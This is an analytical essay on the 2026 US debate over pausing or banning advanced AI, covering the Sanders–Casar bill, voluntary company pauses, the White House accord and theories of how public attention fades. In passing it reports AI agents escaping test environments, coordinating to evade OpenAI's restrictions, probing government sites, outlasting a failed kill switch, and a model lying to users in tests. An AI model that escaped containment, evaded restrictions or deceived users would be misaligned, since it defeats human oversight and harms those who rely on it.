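The calls followed a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and sometimes got into live systems. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed such failures, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a summary of the month by the London law firm Fladgate.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, made the most drastic demand on 3 September, before the company heads spoke. They announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed. OpenAI began releasing its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

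On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build systems that improve themselves, as reported in The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes his warning on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade".

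Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking companies to improve their models more slowly. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*, Coxon's message prompted the essay. The message may have affected the timing, but Amodei had said earlier in 2026 that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did so too. Sanders had already quoted that remark in a bill he introduced in March, which is on GovInfo.

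| Who | What they wanted or offered | Would development stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Outside evaluators with permanent access to companies, common safety standards, coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments | No, it would slow down |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed with Amodei and postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing until 2027 | No |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Agreed, and proposed that competitors test one another's models before release | No |
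| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agreed with Amodei | No |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Saw no need for coordination, because companies already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace | No |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Opposed new AI rules, but said laboratories that cannot contain their experiments should shut down | Only at those laboratories |
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | A pause until federal rules exist and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Yes |

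Amodei proposed pacing, but Fladgate's account of the plan gives no target rate, threshold or end date, so nobody could say how much slowing would be enough. Permanent evaluators would not by themselves slow a company down, but they could see whether it had slowed. OpenAI and Anthropic later began negotiating a binding agreement to probe each other's models for weaknesses. The agreement would cover only models already on sale, so it would reveal little about the pace of training.

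Anthropic also gave critics of voluntary measures an example that month when it declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Fladgate calls this a first for a major model. The company may have had good reasons, but an evaluator whose access depends on the company's consent can lose it when it is needed.

### The pauses companies made themselves

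Companies did stop some of their own work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. The paused training was meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

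OpenAI stopped more work in late September, saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that the company would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved adept at lying to users in tests. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Meta had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, and that Zuckerberg cited the delay when he argued that the industry needed no general slowdown.

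These halts went well beyond anything companies announced in response to the 2023 letter. They also weaken the claim that no leading company would ever stop while its competitors continued. But OpenAI stopped after a break-in that had embarrassed it in front of customers and Congress, so its conduct is little evidence of what a company would do because of a forecast. Each company also chose what to stop and when to resume. OpenAI started its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later, and outsiders cannot tell whether the pause delayed Astra.

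Sanders and Casar wanted to hold AI companies to their earlier promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, points out that in 2025 Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if a system became too dangerous and safeguards were missing. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors said none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back up these commitments. That was too harsh on 3 September, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training, though both pauses were partial and Anthropic had weakened its original promise in February.

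### Why Trump, Johnson and others refused

On 14 September Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a hoax. He also argued against new measures, writing that AI needed only a strong and smart president as a guardrail and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said made only China happy.

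The point about existing powers is the easiest to defend, as the export-control directive against Anthropic in June had shown. But that directive covered two models, while Amodei was worried about the pace of the whole industry. At least one Republican, Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, rejected the hoax claim, although he too wanted the industry to regulate itself first, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

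Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, thought the talk of extinction was overstated, but his main argument was about the race with China. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said on 13 September. He told CNN the same day that the country would lose the race if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI. This is a serious objection to the bill from Sanders and Casar, but a much weaker one to Amodei, who had not asked for a moratorium, and to an emergency session, which could have passed a reporting requirement that would have taken companies a few days' work.

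Both sides of the American debate could cite Chinese officials. On 14 September China's spy chief warned that AI could endanger the Communist Party's control of the country, so Beijing may have its own reasons for caution. But the foreign ministry responded to the debate by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", the Los Angeles Times reported. Neither statement shows whether China would slow down.

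David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and now co-chair of his science council, told companies that feared their own models to slow down on their own. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he wrote. He added that they had a selfish reason to be careful, because they could face huge product-liability claims after a damaging cyberattack. Johnson agreed that companies could "self-police".

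Sacks was right that a company does not need permission to slow down alone, but a company that does so risks losing ground to its competitors. Amodei wanted to solve that problem by having companies slow down together. He requested a narrow waiver because competitors who agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law. Liability claims help less than Sacks suggested, because they come after the damage, and the damage from the botnet Amodei described could easily exceed what a company is able to pay.

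Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted an exemption while lobbying for new rules. He said people could see this as "moat digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Trump was suspicious for nearly the opposite reason, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

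The same rules are unlikely to both ruin the leading companies and entrench them. Ferguson's version is more plausible, because a leading company may gain if everyone behind it also has to slow down. Much depends on what the waiver allows. Companies could abuse a right to agree on release dates much more easily than a right to agree on safety tests, especially if officials could attend the meetings.

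### Action without a pause

Many politicians wanted Congress to act. Former president Barack Obama urged Democrats to prepare a framework for "a very public conversation" and to put AI at the centre of their agenda. Hillary Clinton, a former secretary of state, wanted a commission to work as fast as the programme that produced Covid-19 vaccines, and wanted the government to involve China. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, demanded a classified briefing on frontier AI testing, China's access to advanced chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks.

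Some members of the House asked for quicker action on AI, but not for a pause. A group of Democrats asked Johnson to postpone the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions ten members from both parties who asked the House leadership to speed up existing bills.

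Politicians on both sides invoked national security. Obama and Clinton urged their party to treat AI as an acute national security crisis, in the words of the Los Angeles Times, while Johnson cited national security as a reason not to impose a moratorium. Obama and Clinton saw the danger as coming at least partly from the technology itself, whereas Johnson was mostly concerned about China.

On 8 October Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, and Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, agreed that slowing AI down was not an option. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that both instead backed powers to shut down dangerous systems. Guthrie thought a global pause would be hard to enforce. "China's not going to stop," he said. He wanted Congress to focus on immediate threats such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

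Guthrie and Lieu's position depends on people being able to shut a model down. On 20 September, an automated kill switch failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Guthrie and Lieu could say that the engineers did succeed, and that the failure is a reason to require better switches. People who want a pause would ask what a more capable model might do in that time.

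### What the Sanders and Casar bills would do

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September, as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day, as H.R. 10538. The bills combined a temporary pause on some systems with a permanent ban on others.

The pause would apply to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach that number in just under twelve days. Real chips would need longer because they rarely run at full speed. A new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust the threshold every year.

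During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (further train a finished model to adjust it) a covered system, or deploy one not yet on the market. Companies could presumably keep selling their existing models but not improve them. Read literally, the ban would also stop a company from retraining a model to fix a newly discovered flaw. The sponsors probably do not want that, since they expect the government to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities.

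Under the bill, the pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. These conditions are administrative, whereas the superintelligence statement of 2025 demanded a scientific consensus. A president who opposed the pause could shorten it by appointing a friendly secretary and getting weak rules approved quickly, while one who liked it could prolong it by leaving posts empty. Even with goodwill, setting up a department would probably take longer than the six months that the signatories of 2023 had in mind.

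Companies that wanted to continue would then have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

What the ban covers depends on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors narrowed in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". That could have included Astra, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly equal to human reasoning. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to the sponsors' release, reprinted in the Orlando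 Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, whatever its general intelligence.

Even the narrower ban may affect current models. Casar said it extended to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. GPT-6.1 Astra had lied to users in tests. If officials counted this as deception, the ban could apply to companies' models long before anyone built a superintelligence.

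People who recklessly violated certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from working in the AI industry for ten years. Companies would risk what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

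The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls for the same purpose. But the domestic pause would begin without waiting for other countries, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to this. Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits with President Xi, who was visiting Washington that week.

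Some employees of AI companies supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". The bill went to a committee in each chamber and had little chance of passing with Republicans in control of both.

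### A voluntary accord instead

Trump and Johnson met the heads of AI companies at the White House on 29 September, six days after Sanders introduced his bill. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

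The name reflects a speech Trump had given a week earlier to the United Nations General Assembly, in which he said that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake and that he would call it "superintelligence". His government therefore adopted "superintelligence" as a general name for AI, which is also the word Sanders and Casar use for the systems they want to outlaw.

The FRONTIER Act falls between the accord and the ban. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July with two more members from each party. It would require audits of large developers. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", which amounts to a power to impose a pause on one company at a time.

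| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding if passed | Binding if passed | None |
| What stops | All development above 10²⁵ operations, until the department has its staff and rules; superintelligence, permanently | One company's development, during an imminent catastrophic risk | Nothing |
| Who checks | A new federal department | Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | An outside auditor for each company |
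| Penalties | Prison, industry bans, dissolution of the company | Civil or criminal penalties | None |
| Position in autumn 2026 | In committee | In committee | Signed on 29 September |

The FRONTIER Act had more support from both parties than the ban, yet LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no progress on the bill between its introduction on 23 July and early September. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, which some safety advocates and Democrats disliked. Trahan said it should "just be the start". She also wanted the Commerce Department to handle AI safety in public view, rather than have it "buried inside the national security apparatus".

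Trump acted contrary to the calls to slow or stop. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

The accord gave Johnson and Sacks roughly what they had recommended, because companies remained free to decide how fast to develop AI. It may still have some effect, since an outside auditor can tell a board things that managers would rather not mention, and someone suing a company after an accident could point to a promise it had broken. But if a company ignored its auditor, no official could use the accord to make it stop.

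### What had changed since 2023

In March 2026 Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. His office's text of the bill, *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence. In September, ideas from these two open letters came before Congress again, as a proposed pause and ban.

The people calling for restraint had changed even more. In 2023 an outside organisation wrote the letter, and Altman found fault with it. In 2026 the calls came from Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who ran the companies that would have to slow down, and some of their employees wanted to go further than they did. This made the warning harder to dismiss as ignorance of the technology. It also made the suspicion of commercial motives more pressing, because three of the largest developers were now discussing joint restraint.

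The evidence had also changed since 2023. The signatories that year mostly asked questions about the future. Amodei's botnet was still a forecast, but Sanders and Casar could cite more than 1,000 agents that had coordinated to get around OpenAI's restrictions, and quote the agents' messages to one another. These incidents show that companies had failed to contain the models they already had. They are weaker evidence of extinction risk, and an official could respond as reasonably with better test environments as with a pause.

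Critics in 2023 had called the letter's threshold unclear, an objection that lost some of its force when the bill proposed a number. A department and criminal penalties would also make domestic enforcement less of a problem, if Congress ever created them. Neither change addresses the race argument, which Trump, Johnson and Guthrie all used. The bill offers only negotiations and export controls against a rival that keeps developing advanced AI.

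People now mostly argued about the calls instead of ridiculing them. In 2023, reporters at the White House had laughed at a question about extinction. In September 2026, senators were investigating existential risks from AI. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would require companies to test for catastrophic dangers and report them, though he was not sure that it would "get any traction".

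Governments outside Washington also reacted without imposing a pause. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she would invite the leading companies to discuss how the European Union could support their efforts to pace development. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a group of experts two months to recommend stronger state laws and ordered work on a kill switch for rogue models. He blamed the federal government for its "abject failure" to create oversight.

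By early October none of these calls had produced a binding limit on training. Guthrie and Lieu both saw an opportunity in the weeks between the November elections and 3 January, when the new Congress would begin. Lieu thought a narrow bill might pass then, but he was sceptical about a comprehensive one.

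## What makes attention to a pause proposal last or fade?

Guthrie and Lieu were counting on the weeks after the November election. By then two months had passed since Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's first essay on pacing. A measure as costly as a pause is unlikely to become law unless legislators and voters still care about it after the events that alarmed them have left the news. Decades before anyone proposed a pause in AI development, researchers began studying how long such interest lasts, mostly using American examples such as pollution, oil spills and nuclear power.

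### Four accounts of attention, and a limit on all of them

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). Specialists know about a problem before the public does. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who feel confident that society can solve the problem. Gradually they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Many become discouraged or bored, and a newer issue takes over. Afterwards the problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than before the alarm, and agencies created while enthusiasm was high often survive.

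Downs thought this cycle was most likely when only a minority suffers from the problem, when a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its causes, and when the problem does not stay exciting. Loss of control of AI meets the first two conditions for now, because few people have suffered from it and many use AI products or own shares in the companies. It fits the third less well, because rogue machines make exciting stories.

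Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) distinguished three "streams" that develop more or less separately: problems, proposals and politics. Officials notice problems through disasters, statistics and complaints. Specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone has a problem that the proposals could solve. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of public mood and pressure from interest groups. When the three come together, a policy window opens, but it soon closes, so advocates need to have a proposal ready.

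Birkland (1997) studied hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. He called an event "focusing" if it is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or potentially harmful, and if officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. Such an event helps people who want change only if they are organised enough to use it. Earthquakes had a community of scientists and engineers who could bring proposals to Congress, while hurricanes largely lacked one.

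*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1993) explains why policy on many subjects barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. A small circle of officials, companies and experts usually controls a subject, and keeps control as long as most people have a favourable image of what it does. Critics can break this control by changing the image or by taking the subject to a different committee, court or level of government. Each success attracts more critics. American nuclear power is one of the book's main examples.

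Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, added that public arenas have limited capacity. A newspaper has only so many pages and a committee only so many hours, so problems compete for attention however serious they are. Drama and novelty help a problem get that attention, which it loses with repetition.

| Account | Prediction for a pause proposal | What would count against it |
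|---|---|---|
| Downs | Interest falls once people learn what a pause would cost | Interest holds or grows after they learn it |
| Kingdon | A pause becomes law only if a workable bill is ready while people see the problem and enough politicians are willing | A law passes with one of these missing |
| Birkland | Attention jumps after an incident, and organised groups turn it into policy | Incidents change nothing even where strong groups exist |
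| Baumgartner and Jones | Little changes for years, then a lot changes quickly once AI has a new image or a different body deals with it | Limits tighten in small, regular steps |
| Hilgartner and Bosk | A bigger story displaces the proposal, whatever the danger | Attention stays the same when rival stories appear |

The accounts of Kingdon and of Baumgartner and Jones are hard to refute while nothing has happened, because their supporters can always say the window has not opened yet or the sudden change is still to come. Downs, like Hilgartner and Bosk, makes predictions that could be checked within months.

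### How to measure what remains

To check them, one needs a measure of persistence. Take the number of searches or news articles about a pause each week. The baseline is the usual number before an event, and the peak is the highest weekly number after it. Persistence is the share of the rise that remains two to three months after the peak:

persistence = (mean of weeks 9 to 12 − baseline) ÷ (peak − baseline)

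With a baseline of 10, a peak of 100 and a mean of 28 in weeks 9 to 12, persistence is (28 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or 20 percent. The middle of that period is 10.5 weeks after the peak. If attention decays exponentially, meaning that the remaining rise shrinks by the same proportion every week, its half-life is therefore 10.5 × ln 2 ÷ ln 5, or about 4.5 weeks.

A half-life assumes exponential decay, which at that rate would bring the weekly number down to about 12 by week 24. If the number were still 28, attention would have settled at a new, higher level, as Downs expected in the last stage, and a half-life would be misleading.

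Real figures for the pause debate are less complete than those in this example. Google searches about extinction risk rose in spring 2023 and then fell back towards their earlier level, but calculating a persistence figure requires the weekly values. The figure also depends on the search term. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for the exact phrase "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout.

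In 2026, volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI, which by then had groups in 17 countries, doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. Sign-ups must have been about 50 a week before the break-in, so the rise was about 631. For 20 percent of that rise to persist, sign-ups in November would have had to average about 176 a week. If the baseline is instead the 100 a week before Coxon spoke, they would have had to average about 216.

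The figures date from October, before weeks 9 to 12, so they show a surge but not whether it lasted. They also count only a few hundred committed people, who may behave differently from millions of newspaper readers. A proper comparison of 2023 and 2026 would count searches or articles each week, using the same terms for both periods, and continue for at least three months after each peak.

### Do repeated incidents keep attention alive?

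By the same arithmetic, a series of incidents could sustain attention that no single one would. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Coxon resigned seven weeks later, on 8 September, and about eight weeks after that, on 5 November, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a report that alarmed many specialists. If a comparable event occurred every eight weeks, each added 90 to the weekly number and the half-life were 4.5 weeks, about 29 percent of each rise would be left when the next event arrived. These remainders would add up, and after several events the weekly number would no longer drop below about 47, nearly five times the baseline.

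But this assumes that the tenth incident shocks people as much as the first. If each adds only half as much as the one before, the weekly number eventually returns to the baseline even though incidents continue. Hilgartner and Bosk would expect something like this, because a repeated story loses its novelty.

PauseAI's figures show no sign of fatigue between July and September, since Coxon's warning brought in far more volunteers than the break-in. But the break-in was a technical failure that took weeks to explain, while Coxon was a person saying that AI could kill everyone. PauseAI also organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin during the week of the warning, which probably attracted some of the new volunteers.

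Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development to slow down, thinks the break-in and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. He expects that it would take another event at least as shocking to build a majority large enough to overcome President Trump's opposition. His view agrees with Birkland, but it is one observer's judgement. Both events also came shortly before an election, when members of Congress had other reasons to respond to voters.

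### What happened to the nuclear freeze

Campaigners for an AI pause have begun to model themselves on the nuclear freeze movement, which kept public attention for about three years. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, which argues for a similar freeze on AI, describes how the idea spread. Peace activists put it on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts, where 59 percent of voters approved it, although the districts also voted for Ronald Reagan. In June 1982 an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York, then the largest protest in American history. Freeze propositions later passed almost everywhere they appeared, in votes that covered about a third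 of the American electorate.

The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, after opponents had weakened it with amendments. Later that month the House released money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected a freeze in the autumn. In 1984 the Democratic presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze and lost 49 of the 50 states to Reagan. The freeze campaign never regained its earlier prominence, and in 1987 it merged with another peace organisation.

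The House voted eleven months after the Central Park rally. With a half-life of 4.5 weeks, less than a thousandth of the rally's effect on attention would have remained by then, so something must have kept renewing that attention. The Nation points to Reagan's officials, one of whom said the country could recover from nuclear war in two to four years, and to the campaign's organisation. Unions, retired admirals and Catholic bishops joined, and each ballot gave local newspapers a new reason to write about the campaign. There was no nuclear attack or other disaster of the kind Birkland studied, so a movement can grow without a focusing event if an existing danger seems to be getting worse.

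Historians and political scientists disagree about why the freeze faded. *A Winter of Discontent* (Meyer, 1990) emphasises that people had less reason to protest after members of Congress adopted a mild form of the idea and Reagan softened his language and returned to arms control. *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign* (Hogan, 1994) argues that support had been wide but shallow, the product of a simple slogan and favourable television coverage. Reagan also offered the public a different answer to the same fear in March 1983, when he proposed a defence against missiles, and Mondale lost to him in the 1984 election.

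These things happened within about two years, so their effects cannot be separated using one case. Polls kept showing large majorities for a freeze while the campaign declined. This favours Hogan's account, since supporters had not changed their minds and still did not make the issue a condition of their vote. But it is also consistent with Meyer's, since voters who believed Reagan was now negotiating could support a freeze and re-elect him.

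It is also unclear whether the campaign failed. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles. Admirers of the freeze say public pressure pushed Reagan towards talks, while his own admirers credit his military build-up for the agreement. Conservatives who reject the comparison with AI also reject the freeze itself. Rothman (2026) recalls in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

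The comparison is weak because Forsberg designed the nuclear freeze to bind both superpowers at once, and expected it to be popular partly for that reason. The bill from Sanders and Casar would stop American companies first and leave limits on other countries to negotiation. Its opponents can object that China has not agreed to anything, which is an easier case to make than the freeze's opponents had when they argued that the Soviet Union would cheat.

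### An election that helped and distracted

An election can preserve attention to a pause proposal that would otherwise fade. On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Wiblin. Some of the winners had campaigned on AI. According to Crowell & Moring, William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and called for a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from the same state, wants to ban both superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable AI systems. Both men will still be in Congress when people have forgotten the events of September.

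It is unclear how much AI contributed to the result. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll, without naming the pollster, in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combines two subjects, so someone worried about an electricity bill would count the same as someone worried about extinction. Voters can also call any number of issues major. Wiblin thinks AI came fourth or fifth among the reasons for the vote against the Republicans. That would still be a large change from March, when Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, though the two rankings come from different methods.

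Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to an unofficial count by the law firm Crowell & Moring. States and counties certify their own results, so any national total depends on which local measures it includes. The votes are firmer evidence than the exit poll in one respect, because people chose an actual restriction rather than just describing their motives, but the restrictions were on buildings in their own area.

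On a Thursday soon after the election, the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent and Nvidia fell 9.3 percent, which the Indian broadcaster NDTV attributed to investors' fears of closer scrutiny and slower expansion. The chip maker AMD fell 17.3 percent, nearly twice as much as Nvidia, so news about individual companies may have played a part. The losses gave people with retirement savings in such shares an early hint of what a slowdown could cost, and Downs would expect enthusiasm for a pause to weaken at that point. A poll that asked shareholders and other people about a pause before and after the fall would test his prediction.

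The result improved the prospects for AI legislation more than the prospects for a pause. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which a minority can use to delay a vote. If all 56 Democrats voted for it, they would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto from Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which means eleven Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get 60 Senate votes but not enough to override a veto, unless its sponsors weakened it until it did little. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream had moved, but a veto could still keep the policy window closed.

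### When other stories take the space

METR published its report two days after the vote. Four of its researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by test scores, mostly because AI models were helping. If models speed up the work of improving models, a pause becomes more urgent to people who fear losing control of AI. The magazine Mother Jones called the report the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm among AI safety specialists, and noted that it came out "amid a midterms-dominated news cycle".

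This looks like a textbook case for Hilgartner and Bosk, and it also shows why they wrote of more than one arena. The report struggled for space in the general news but dominated discussion among specialists, whose attention does not depend on elections in the same way. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government.

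This doesn't show that the election caused the lack of wider coverage, because the report had other disadvantages as news. Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary, and OpenAI soon published richer data on its own models that showed only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. Editors might have given the report little space even in a quiet week. A fair test would compare its coverage with that of similar reports published outside an election.

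By early December, AI stories were competing with each other for coverage, so more attention to AI in general may leave less for a pause. In a single week, the blogger thezvi's long news round-up, *AI #197*, covered advances in code-breaking that led American agencies and companies to urge a change of encryption, a new OpenAI model, a second essay by Amodei and a Senate hearing with the head of Nvidia. He ran out of room and postponed his discussion of another paper until the following week. A daily newspaper will have even less room.

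The Nvidia hearing drew much of the attention that week. Reports had first said that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had resigned after revelations of an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of a data-centre firm in Singapore. The board then reinstated him at Trump's urging, according to The Korea Times' *US senators grill Nvidia CEO over affair with alleged Chinese spy* (2026). He appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. American officials have accused Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang told the senators that he had not known her to be a spy and did not believe he had given her sensitive information.

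Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that the company's chips were probably reaching China illegally, but denied that it had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, according to AP's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026). Senators of both parties criticised him. The committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

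The affair had most features of a focusing event. It was sudden, officials and the public learned of it together, and senators already had proposals for tighter export controls. Even before the hearing, Crowell & Moring had expected Congress to take up such controls. But the affair drew attention to who gets the chips. A senator who concludes from it that Nvidia's products should be kept out of China has a reason to protect the American lead, which a pause would put at risk.

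Some politicians tried to draw a broader lesson from the scandal. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Huang's conduct showed why he "cannot be trusted" and why Congress had to pass laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Wiblin argues that stronger controls would help the United States negotiate an AI treaty with China. It is not yet clear whether the scandal drew people into the wider debate or away from it.

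### What happens when the industry's leaders agree

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his announcement in full. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

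He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. Six weeks would use up about 23 percent of a six-month lead, or 12 percent of a twelve-month lead.

Outsiders cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that the company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between models. In a separate comment, another reader pointed out that the company was also moving researchers from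 capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice regardless of the dates.

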